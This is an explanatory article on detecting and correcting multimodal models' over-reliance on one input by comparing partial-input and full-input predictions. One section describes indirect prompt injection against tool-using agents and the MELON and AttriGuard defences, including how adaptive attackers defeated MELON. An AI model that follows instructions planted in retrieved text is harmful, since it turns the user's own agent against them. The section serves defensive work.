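# Correcting a model's over-reliance on one input by comparing partial-input and full-input predictions

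## The problem of leaning on one input, and the idea behind the correction

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. A correct answer normally depends on both, yet many models have answered from the question and neglected the image. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" when given a photograph of green bananas and asked their colour. Similar errors occur in other tasks whose input has several parts, such as checking a claim against evidence. One remedy is to retrain the model in a way that discourages the error. Another is to leave the trained model unchanged, make a second prediction from the question alone, and subtract part of that prediction from the original one.

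### Why training makes shortcuts pay

Models of this kind learn from a large set of examples, each with a recorded correct answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers match the recorded ones as often as possible, regardless of how it arrives at them. If most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, then "yellow" is usually right, and the link between the words of the question and that answer is much easier to learn than finding the banana in the image and judging its colour. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one dataset, 80% of the training answers about the colour of bananas are "yellow", while most of the test answers are "green". A shortcut is a pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it.

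Many shortcuts come from the way people collect data. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured them in a widely used set of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and seldom asked about things that were not there. The team tried to repair the dataset by showing workers 24 similar images and asking them to pick one that gave the same question a different answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no such image. In a typical case, they needed a banana that was not yellow. Even on the repaired dataset, a model that received only the question scored 43%. Always giving the most common answer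 scored 24%, and the best model that also received the image scored 59%.

Shortcuts can occur in either part of the input. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) examined a dataset for detecting sarcasm in posts with pictures. They found that posts containing the word "weather" and posts showing a ceramic mug were both labelled "sarcastic" unusually often.

Newer models have largely stopped making the banana error. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, making a strawberry blue for example, and three newer models named the displayed colour correctly more than 80% of the time. But the models leaned too heavily on the image when asked what colour *most* strawberries are. Their accuracy fell from about 85% with an ordinary picture to between 38% and 47% with the blue strawberry.

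Models still make the older error when the conflict is less familiar. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that count two legs on a picture of a three-legged peacock. Ordinary tests can hide such errors, since the shortcut and the image usually lead to the same answer. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the images in a set of commonsense questions with noise, and eight models still averaged about 95%. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, are several generations old, so the figure is better evidence about the questions than about the best current systems.

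### Terms, and the correction in one formula

A component is one separable part of an input, such as the image, the question, the claim or the retrieved document. The full-input prediction is the set of scores a model gives to the possible answers when it receives every component. A component-only prediction is the set of scores a model gives when it receives only one component, or part of one. It can come from the same model with the image blanked out, or from a separate model that receives only questions, as in Niu and colleagues' work. Over-reliance means that one component determines the model's answer even though the task requires the others too.

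A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer, and it can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and depend only on the differences between logits. The margin between two answers is the first answer's score minus the second's, so it is positive when the first answer scores higher. A forward pass is one run of the model over an input. The compute needed for inference, which is the use of a model after training, is usually measured in forward passes.

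The correction lowers each answer's full-input score by a fixed fraction of the score that the same answer receives from one component alone:

corrected score = full-input score − α × component-only score

The number α is the correction strength, typically between 0 and 1. The answer with the highest corrected score wins. Some invented logits for the photograph of green bananas show the effect:

| Answer | Full input | Question only | Corrected (α = 0.5) |
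|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| green | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.35 |
| white | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Before the correction, "yellow" has a probability of 58% and "green" 39%. Afterwards, "green" has 55% and "yellow" 39%. "Yellow" leads "green" by 0.4 with the full input, but by 1.5 with the question alone. The corrected margin is the full-input margin minus α times the question-only margin. With α = 0.5, this is 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.35, so "green" wins. Any α above about 0.27 would have been enough to put "green" ahead.

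Suppose the photograph shows yellow bananas instead. The question is the same, so its scores are too, but the image adds strong support for "yellow" and the full-input margin might be 4. The correction subtracts the same 0.75, and "yellow" still wins easily. The subtraction reduces the advantage an answer would have with any picture, so the support that depends on this particular picture counts for relatively more.

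The correction subtracts only a fraction of the component-only score because part of what the question contributes is legitimate. Niu and colleagues distinguish "bad" language bias, such as the association of bananas with yellow, from "good" language context, such as the opening words "what color", which narrow the answers to colours. A model should keep the good context, but a component-only score mixes the two. The formula therefore rests on the assumption that a high score from one component alone is mostly undeserved. When the image and the text each contain sound evidence for the same answer, this assumption is false and the subtraction penalises the right answer.

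### From testing datasets to correcting predictions

Researchers first used predictions from part of an input to test datasets. Much of this work was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, but two groups trained classifiers to try. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%. They traced the result to the habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers often added a negation to contradict the premise, added a purpose to write something that was only possible, and replaced a word like "dog" with "animal" to write something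 that followed. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and on six of them did better than always choosing the most common label.

A high partial-input score proves that the data contains a shortcut, but a model given the full input may not rely on it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point in its title. A low score does not rule out shortcuts, because some require a little of both parts of the input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a hypothesis-only classifier's score rose from 70.1% to 74.6% when it also received a single word of the premise.

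The next step was to use the weak, partial model while training the main one. This required a test on which shortcuts fail. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) had supplied one, VQA-CP, by re-splitting an existing dataset so that the most common answers differ between training and testing. For "what sport" questions, for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training part and "skiing" in the test part. Cadene and colleagues then attached a question-only branch to a visual question answering model. During training, the branch's output multiplies the main model's scores, which changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In their illustration, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and rises from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The main model therefore learns little from examples that can be answered from the question alone and more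 from those where the question misleads. After training, only the main model is used. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 47.1% on the second version of VQA-CP, but fell from 63.1% to 61.2% on a standard test, where the old shortcuts still work.

Fact-checking research followed a similar course. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that on FEVER, a popular fact-checking dataset, classifiers given only the claim were competitive with the best models that also received the evidence. Their remedy was also applied during training. It was a regularisation method (an added constraint on learning) that weakens the effect of giveaway cues in the claims.

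Niu and colleagues then applied the correction at inference, keeping the question-only branch after training and subtracting its effect from the full prediction. Applying this to Cadene and colleagues' model, with one additional learned number, raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 47.1% to 54.7% and lowered accuracy on the standard test from 61.2% to 60.5%. The branch still had to be trained, but Wu and colleagues describe a version that needs no additional training. The same model makes predictions from the incidental content of the text and of the image, and the correction subtracts a fraction of each.

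Researchers have since applied the idea to models that write free text, from text alone or from an image and text. These models produce their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the subtraction happens at every token. The second set of logits comes from a reduced or damaged input, such as a blurred image or a prompt without the retrieved document. This version is called contrastive decoding.

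### What correction at inference offers, and what it leaves in place

Correction at inference requires only the model's scores and a way to obtain a component-only prediction, whereas retraining requires the training data, access to the weights, and the computing power to run training again. An operator can add the correction to a finished model, set α separately for each task, and switch it off where it does harm. Retraining fixes these choices in the weights. Wu and colleagues note that building the subtraction directly into training takes three forward passes at every step and can make the calculation numerically unstable. They instead trained the model to give wrong labels when it received only incidental content. However, a retrained model can answer in a single pass, while a corrected one needs additional predictions each time.

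The correction also does not remove the cause of the error, so the model makes the same mistake on the same photograph when the subtraction is left out. Wu and colleagues write that the method operates externally and does not fundamentally change what the model has learned.

The subtraction also cannot supply evidence that the full-input prediction lacks. If the image has no influence on a model's scores, the full-input and question-only scores are identical. Every corrected score is then (1 − α) times the original, and the ranking of the answers does not change for any α below 1. For the correction to select "green", the green of the bananas must already have raised that answer's score, even if not by enough to win.

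*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tests three models on images that contradict common sense. Drawing eight answers instead of one raised the chance that at least one was correct by 15 to 22 points. The paper interprets this as a sign that the visual evidence is present but suppressed. Some of the rise must be luck, because eight guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one.

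The experiments by Wang and colleagues are harder to explain by luck. They put 16 solved examples into the prompt, without changing any weights, and compared altered images with ordinary ones. In the largest model they tested, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the altered images and by only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. In another model, they blocked the parts of the image representation that encoded the familiar object, such as the peacock, but not those that encoded its legs. Accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of other parts at random helped less. These results suggest that many such errors can be corrected without retraining, but they do not show that subtracting scores would work as well, since neither intervention did that. The solved examples did not reliably help where the underlying ability was weak. When the task was to count 8 to 16 plain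 shapes, accuracy rose for some numbers and fell for others. Wang and colleagues conclude that supplying missing abilities still requires changes to the data, the training or the architecture.

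## How to test whether a model leans on one input

An operator should test for over-reliance before correcting it, because subtracting a component-only score makes sense only if the model relies too heavily on that component. The basic test compares the model's answers to the whole input with its answers to each component alone. This test takes little compute, but tests that change a component instead of removing it give better evidence.

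### Running the comparison

The test needs a set of cases with known answers. For visual question answering, the operator runs the model three times on each case, once with the image and question, once with only the question, and once with only the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish evaluation of vision-language models (models that take both images and text), follows this plan. Its text-only run removes the image but leaves the prompt and scoring rules unchanged. Its image-only run removes the question but keeps the answer options for multiple-choice items. Models can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone, so a high score in that run doesn't prove the image was enough.

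Both single-component runs are necessary because a model can neglect either the image or the text. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. On a standard set of tasks, every model performed well even after the researchers removed the instruction, which suggests a familiar scene was enough to trigger the action the model had learned for it.

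The operator should record the model's scores as well as its answers. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blacked out an object in photographs and asked models whether it was there. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original photographs and 90% of the altered ones. But across the models, the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" shrank. Blacking out the object usually didn't change the scores enough to change the answer, so counting answers alone would have missed most of the effect.

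Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models with and without images. One model, gpt-5-nano, gave no readable answer to 10% of the questions with the image and 68% without it. Counting those replies as wrong makes a model seem to depend on the image when it has only declined to guess.

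### What each pattern of answers suggests

The next step is to sort the cases by which predictions agree. *MMoE* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) calls a case redundant if both component-only predictions match the full one, unique if only one does, and synergistic if neither does. For example, a sarcastic post that pairs a picture of a bleak winter with a text about a happy spring is synergistic, because neither part is sarcastic alone. ALBEF, an older model, had an F1 score for detecting sarcasm of about 89% in redundant cases and about 24% in synergistic ones. F1 is a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

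Recording which answers are correct makes the sorting more informative:

| Text only | Image only | Full input | What the pattern suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | Redundant evidence: each component points to the answer | Which component the model used, or whether either clue is sound |
| right | wrong | right | The text is enough | Whether the text contains real evidence or a shortcut |
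| wrong | wrong | right | The model combines the two | Whether it combined them properly or guessed well |
| wrong | right | the same wrong answer as text only | Over-reliance on the text | Whether the image-only answer was luck |
| right | right | wrong | The components interfere with each other | What causes the interference |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | The case is too hard, or its recorded answer is wrong | Whether the model used either component |

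The second and fourth rows also apply with text and image swapped. A correction might fix the cases in the fourth row, and an operator can use such patterns to decide when to apply one.

Some of these patterns arise by chance. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the full input and 40% with the text alone. If the two sets of correct answers were independent, 24% of the questions (0.6 × 0.4) would still fall into both. Only an overlap above 24% is evidence of a link.

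Degtiarev and colleagues applied this reasoning to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that its makers had filtered so that the image would be essential. On 303 of them, or 20.2%, the three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. The team then shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times to break any link between a question's two results. The shuffled data still gave a share of 17.0%, so the excess over chance was 3.2 percentage points. This excess was largest in mathematics and science, where a model may be able to answer without the image. All three models got 164 of the 303 questions wrong both with and without the image, which shows a shared failure but not whether text can replace the image. All three answered only 26 of the 303 correctly without the image.

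### A shortcut in the data and a shortcut in the model

The data and the model need separate tests because a full-input model may not use a shortcut that its data allow. Researchers ran both tests on the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER's claims without any of the evidence. It labeled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough evidence, and was right 61.7% of the time. Always giving the same label would have scored 33.3%, and the leading system that used the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than the claim-only classifier. The main cause was that annotators had made false claims by altering existing ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted". General knowledge explained less of the result. A simpler claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with word representations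 learned from other text, and 54.1% when it started from random ones.

To test the models themselves, the team built a symmetric test set. One original claim was that Stanley Williams had stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence, which placed him in a Los Angeles street gang, refuted it. They wrote a second pair in which the claim was that he had moved from Cuba to California at 15, and the evidence refuted it by stating that he had never left Cuba. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produced two supported claims. Every claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that sees only the claim can do no better than 50%.

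Three systems that did receive the evidence scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER pairs, but only 56% to 59% on the new ones. Scores so close to 50% mean the systems made little use of the evidence. The new pairs may have been somewhat harder because people wrote them by hand for this test, but they were clear enough to label, since two annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample. The team's change to training recovered only about 3 points. A later method, CLEVER, instead subtracts the claim-only prediction at inference.

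Current datasets have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge with images.

Natural language inference models learned to use the context, or premise, even though their training data let them guess labels without it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* compares this to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person must cheat to do well without the context, but may still learn to do the task properly when it is available. To test this, the researchers chose examples that a simple model, usually one without access to the context, had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the context by hand to change the right label, and left the hypothesis, which contained the giveaway words, unchanged. For example,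 the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from the premise once the scene is moved to the Sahara.

The researchers made 600 such examples, half of them from SNLI. A model trained on the full, flawed data labelled about 73% of the SNLI half correctly, where guessing among three labels would give 33%. A model that only counted words and short phrases got 16%. The other half came from a related task with two labels, and the full-input model got about 75% right. The shortcut still had some effect on this model, whose accuracy was 91% on ordinary SNLI examples but only 42% when the edit turned a "neutral" example into one where the hypothesis followed from the premise. These results refute the claim that flawed data always produce a model that ignores context, but the study covers only one model and two datasets, so it does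 not show that such models are rare.

### Swapping one component for another

Hand-written edits are slow to make, but removing a component can also be a problem because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half the pair is missing. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA did consistently worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it is built on, although both received the same text. LLaVA's answers without an image were therefore not simply what Vicuna would have said. If a prediction changes when the image is removed, the model may have needed the image, or it may handle a missing image badly.

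*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing the component with another of the same kind. In natural language inference, the test keeps the hypothesis and substitutes the premise from a random example. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label becomes "neutral". The test uses only cases where the model originally predicted a different label. It makes five random swaps for each case and measures how often the prediction changes. A model that keeps predicting "contradiction" whatever the premise is must be relying on the hypothesis.

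The team applied the test to ten datasets. On RTE, a language-inference dataset with few shortcuts, the answer changed in 97% to 100% of cases. On MNLI, where a model given only the hypothesis could reach 62% accuracy, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label, the answer changed in 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The worst model kept its answer for more than half of the unrelated premises. But a strong shortcut in the data did not always have this effect. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models given only one component scored 32 to 71 points above the simplest baseline, yet models given both components changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

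On a visual question answering dataset, two models changed their answers about 65% of the time when the image was swapped and about 90% of the time when the question was swapped. Elazar and colleagues describe this as greater attention to images, but by their own definition these rates indicate greater attention to questions. Part of the gap does not indicate over-reliance on the question, because swapping the image sometimes leaves the correct answer unchanged. This happened in 4 of 25 image swaps checked by hand, mostly because the answer to a yes-or-no question was still "no".

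Ordinary accuracy can hide such differences. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on MNLI, but the share of its answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%. Adding swapped pairs labelled "neutral" to T5-large's training data raised the model's share from 72% to almost 100% but left its accuracy at 89.3%.

The method depends on random pairs being unrelated. The team checked 50 pairs per dataset and found that 92% to 100% were unrelated, except in SNLI, where only 70% were. Many SNLI sentences describe a man or a woman who could be the same person, so the team left that dataset out. A model can also pass the test just by counting shared words, because random pairs share few words and its answer would change every time.

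A random swap is also a fairly easy test because it changes the whole component. Small edits are a harder test. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that differed in one countable detail, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the 197 ordinary images. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same, now incorrect, answer for the edited image. Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a photograph with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was there. Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

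For yes-or-no questions, an unchanged answer may be luck, since a guess has an even chance of matching the earlier answer. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by blurring the image in seven steps and counting an answer as unchanged only if it stays the same at every step. A model that guessed each time would pass this test once in 128 tries. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, roughly half the answers did not change, although no outlines were visible at the strongest blur. More than 90% of those answers were scored as correct on the benchmark, even though they did not depend on the detail in the picture.

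### Finding out what decided a single answer

The swap test gives a rate for a whole dataset. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, divide the credit for one decision between the image, the text and the combination of the two. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, first looks for small edits to the image and the text that together change the model's answer. Separate generative models propose the edits, so that the altered inputs still look natural. The method then scores the *original* answer on four inputs, made by pairing the original or edited image with the original or edited text. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the probability of all the other answers together. Three subtractions follow:

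image contribution = score with only the image restored − score with both edited

text contribution = score with only the text restored − score with both edited

interaction = score of the original input − score with both edited − image contribution − text contribution

Suppose the original input scores 3.0 and the version with both the image and the text edited scores −1.5. Restoring only the image gives 2.0, and restoring only the text gives −1.0. Of the 4.5-point difference, the image then contributes 3.5, the text 0.5 and their interaction 0.5, so the image determined the answer.

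Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that they had trained to depend on either the image or the text. It correctly identified which one the classifier depended on for all 100 inputs per classifier, as did one earlier method, InterSHAP. They also planted shortcuts, such as a hospital's mark on X-rays labelled abnormal, and flagged predictions whose division of credit between image and text was unusual for the model. At one threshold, this caught every case that relied on an image shortcut and 74% of those that relied on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81% of the text cases, with false alarms on 4% to 7% of clean inputs. These rates come from groups of at most 15 cases.

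The planted shortcuts affected only 2% to 6% of inputs, which helped the method because it detects unusual reliance. It could miss a common shortcut, such as FEVER's negations, because relying on it would look normal. An unusual division of credit can also be legitimate, for example when an X-ray is decisive, so someone has to inspect the edits to judge. Finding the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, which suits an audit better than live use.

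### Detecting when untrusted text steers an agent

Comparing partial and full inputs is also useful in security. An agent is a model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, for example to read web pages or send email. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page or message that the agent will read. The user's task and the retrieved text are two parts of the agent's input, and the danger is that the retrieved text alone determines what the agent does.

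*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that tests whether an agent's tool calls depend on the user's task or only on retrieved text, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Before the agent acts, the defence runs it again with the same text, but replaces the user's task with a neutral request to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it. If the agent plans nearly the same tool call in both runs, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's task, and the defence stops the agent. The second run may reach the attacker's instruction sooner because it doesn't have to complete the user's task, so the defence stores that run's tool calls and compares the agent's later actions with them too.

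On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases, four kinds of attack succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o an average of 16.06% of the time without MELON and 0.24% with it. For the most effective kind, the rate fell from 51% to about 1%. These success rates differ from detection rates because many attacks fail even without a defence.

MELON raised a false alarm on 9.28% of harmless tasks, or nine cases. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks. They may be, but the retrieved text is also supposed to direct the agent in these cases, and agreement between the two runs cannot distinguish them from an attack. The agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks with MELON and 80% without it. False-alarm rates also vary by setting. *Passing the Test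 You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, advises operators to measure false-alarm rates on their own agent's tool outputs, since the rate on ordinary prose does not predict them.

MELON compares only tool calls. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply, such as by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

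He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, reverse the test by keeping the user's task and rewriting the retrieved text so that it keeps its facts but no longer gives instructions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. The model should still make any tool call that the user's task supports, and the defence blocks calls that the model no longer makes after the rewrite. He, Zhu and colleagues also found that MELON failed against most attackers who knew how it worked and adapted to it.

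## Ways to obtain a component-only prediction

The correction subtracts a second set of scores, which researchers obtain in several ways. Some train a separate model, or an extra branch of the main model, on one component of the input. Others run the trained model again on a reduced input. Depending on the method, the second prediction may reflect everything the component contributes, only the incidental part of that contribution, or only the model's general preference for certain answers.

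An example from Wu and colleagues shows the possible reduced inputs. The task is to decide whether a post with a picture is sarcastic, and its text reads "nothing says equality like discrimination".

| Second input | Text | Image | What the prediction measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | nothing says equality like discrimination | none | Everything the text contributes, including sound evidence |
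| Context-only text | nothing says [MASK] like [MASK] | none | What the remaining, supposedly incidental words contribute |
| Context-only image | none | the picture with its main content faded out | What the background contributes |
| Empty | none | none | The model's preference among the labels |

### A separate model trained on one component

CLEVER, a fact-checking method from *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trains two models independently. Both start from BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapted to classification. One learns to label a claim as supported or refuted from the claim and its evidence, and the other learns to predict the same labels from the claim alone. CLEVER then subtracts the claim-only model's output from the first model's output.

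A separate claim-only model requires labelled data and a second training run, but no access to the main model's internals. It also avoids the problem of blank inputs, because it was trained only on claims, so a claim without evidence matches its training data.

The claim-only model learns anything in the claims that predicts the label. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the claim and the evidence list the same states where the electric chair is an optional form of execution, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The claim-only model gave "supported" a probability of 98%. The team attributes this to the word "is", which is strongly associated with that label. But 71% of the training examples were labeled "supported", so part of the 98% may reflect how common the label was.

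The main weakness of a separate model is that it shows what can be learned from claims, which may differ from what the main model has learned. Another of the team's examples is a claim that a game developer was founded after 2000, when the evidence gives 1994. The claim-only model gave "supported" 87%, but the main model had already given "refuted" 76%. The main model was evidently using the evidence, so the claim-only score overstated the main model's reliance on the claim. The subtraction did no harm here because the claim-only prediction was wrong. If it had been right, the subtraction would have penalised the correct answer even though the main model was not over-relying on the claim.

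Xu and colleagues report a related failure, in which subtracting the claim-only scores removes useful information about the claim. Their example is the claim that Scandinavia includes the remote Norwegian islands of Svalbard and Jan Mayen. It contains no obvious giveaway, so the claim-only scores do not represent a shortcut.

### A branch inside the main model

CF-VQA, Niu and colleagues' method, builds the question-only prediction into the model. One branch receives the question and the image, a second receives only the question, and an optional third receives only the image. Each branch scores every possible answer, and a formula combines the scores. Training reduces the error of the combined scores and of each single-component branch at the same time.

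To get the question-only prediction, the method keeps the question branch's scores and replaces those of the other branches with a constant, *c*, which is the same for every answer. The constant stands for a guess made with no information, since a neural network cannot process an input that isn't there. The usual formula then combines the scores. In the version that did best on VQA-CP, the formula is:

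combined score = log σ(question score + image score + joint score)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant *c* favours no answer, but it affects how much the combined scores differ between answers. Suppose the question branch gives "yellow" 2.0 and "green" 0.5. Their combined scores differ by about 1.40 if *c* is −2, by 0.35 if *c* is 0, and by less than 0.01 if *c* is 2. Training therefore adjusts *c* until the question-only probabilities are about as concentrated on a few answers as the full-input ones. Otherwise the subtraction could have almost no effect, or it could outweigh the full prediction.

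Niu and colleagues also tried constants that differed between answers as the stand-in for the missing image. With the formula above, accuracy on VQA-CP was 55.1% with a single constant, 38.1% with constants that followed each answer's frequency in training, and 27.5% with constants learned freely during training. The underlying model scored 38.5% without any correction, so only the single constant improved accuracy with this formula. A second formula was less sensitive to the choice of constant, with accuracy of 51.3% for the single constant and 46.3% for the frequency-based ones.

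The question branch, like a claim-only model, learns legitimate clues along with the shortcuts. The branches train together, so the method also changes the main model, and an operator cannot add it to a model that is already trained.

### The same model with a component removed

Running the trained model again on only part of the input requires no further training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Extracting or Guessing?*, where the task is to decide which of two events in a text happened first. In one of their examples, someone sees a doctor and then gets sicker. An earlier model predicted that the sickness came first, presumably because people usually see a doctor after falling ill.

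The method runs the model three times. The first run uses the full text. The second uses the attention mask, which controls which words the model can use, to hide everything except the two event words, "see" and "sick". This shows what the model predicts from those words alone. The third run uses an empty input to show which label the model tends to predict without any text. The correction subtracts a fraction of each of these two predictions from the full-text prediction.

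Both extra predictions come from the model being corrected, so they measure that model's own tendencies, whereas a claim-only model's predictions reflect what a different model learned from the same data. The event-only prediction reflects both the event words and some of the model's preference for common labels, so subtracting both predictions removes part of that preference twice. Choosing the two correction strengths together can compensate for this.

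Removing a whole component also makes it impossible to distinguish a shortcut from a reasonable inference. For example, when the text is unclear, it is reasonable to guess that people fall ill before they see a doctor. That guess is an error only when the text states the opposite, but the correction subtracts the same amount in both cases.

### Building an empty input

An empty input is hard to make because most models need numbers where the text and image would be. *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents MCIS, a method for correcting models that rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to +3 using the words, the voice and the picture. MCIS makes an empty input by replacing each component's features (the numbers that represent it inside the model) with their average over the whole training set.

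The average input gets the same score for every clip, so this part of the correction is a fixed offset. If that score is +0.4, the correction lowers every clip's score by the same fraction of 0.4. Replacing the averages with random features lowered the F1 scores of five corrected models by 0.7 to 0.9 points on MOSEI, a large set of such clips.

In *TFCD*, a method for detecting sarcasm in posts with pictures, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues assume that a model with no input guesses each label with equal probability. Taken literally, this cannot correct anything, because subtracting the same amount from both labels leaves their order unchanged. The paper reports gains from this step, so the subtracted scores must have been unequal. Perhaps the equal values went into an earlier part of the model, which turned them into unequal scores. CF-VQA avoids this problem because its constant replaces only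 the missing branches, and the question's scores still differ from answer to answer.

The paper also misstates which label is more common. It says that sarcastic posts make up 56.4% of one training set, but its own table counts 8,642 out of 19,816, or 43.6%. If a model trained on this set leans towards "sarcastic" when its input is empty, label frequency cannot be the reason. An operator should therefore compare the model's empty-input prediction with the label counts before assuming that the counts explain it.

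### Masking the content that should decide the answer

A context-only input hides the content that should decide the answer and keeps the rest, in an attempt to measure the shortcut alone. If the masking hid the right content and the model still favours one label, the remaining context must be responsible.

The idea of masking words came from work on text alone. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, distinguished a bias towards certain labels from a bias caused by certain keywords. TFCD applies their masking to posts with pictures. It uses a dictionary, built with a sentiment-analysis library, to pick out the meaningful words, replaces each with [MASK], and sets the image features to zero. A keyword that hints at the label, like "weather", is meant to stay visible so that the prediction shows its influence. MCIS works in much the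 same way, masking about 69% of the words on average and setting the voice and picture features to zero.

Both methods look for incidental content only in the text. Wu and colleagues' method, Multimodal Inference Debiasing (MID), also looks for it in the image. For the text, MID prompts a large language model to list the words that carry the meaning, replaces those words with [MASK], and runs the main model on the result with the image masked out. The team asked for the meaningful words because models answered imprecisely when asked directly for the irrelevant ones.

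The image takes more steps:

1. A vision-language model writes a description of the picture.
2. MID extracts the attention scores, which indicate how much each word of the description drew on each small patch of the picture. It averages the scores from a few of the model's last layers.
3. It arranges the averages in a grid that matches the patches, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and increases the contrast between high and low scores.
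4. It smooths the grid to avoid hard edges and enlarges it to the size of the picture.
5. It blends the grid with the picture so that the high-scoring regions fade.
6. The main model makes a prediction from the faded picture with the text masked out.

The description is supposed to be neutral, because a question about sarcasm could steer the attention scores towards whatever the model already associates with sarcasm. The published prompt does not mention sarcasm, but it includes the post's text and a request to identify which parts of the picture agree with or contradict that text, which is close to the main model's task.

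In the example from the start of this section, MID masks "equality" and "discrimination" in the text and hides a strip with a headline in the picture, leaving a plain studio background. The correction raises the probability of "sarcastic", the right answer, from 79% to 99%. Wu and colleagues conclude that background cues had supported "not sarcastic", but the figures do not establish this. Subtracting 0.20 from both original probabilities, 0.79 and 0.21, favours neither label, yet it leaves 0.59 and 0.01, which give "sarcastic" 98% when rescaled to add up to 1.

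### How masking goes wrong

The same example shows how hard it is to separate meaning from context. "Nothing says [MASK] like [MASK]" is a stock pattern for sarcastic remarks, and Wu and colleagues list it among the reasons the post is sarcastic, so the masked text still contains real evidence of sarcasm. If the model recognises the pattern, the correction will lower the score of the right answer.

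Their second example has the opposite problem. The writer of a post defends someone called Jongin against the charge of being "extra" and "too much", and asks whether the critics' own favourites are even "enough". The post is not sarcastic, but the model gave "sarcastic" 53%. Wu and colleagues blame the quoted words, which often occur in sarcastic posts. The correction did produce the right answer, with 72% for "not sarcastic", but their explanation does not fit the method. MID masked those words, so the resulting prediction cannot measure their influence, and subtracting it cannot remove that influence.

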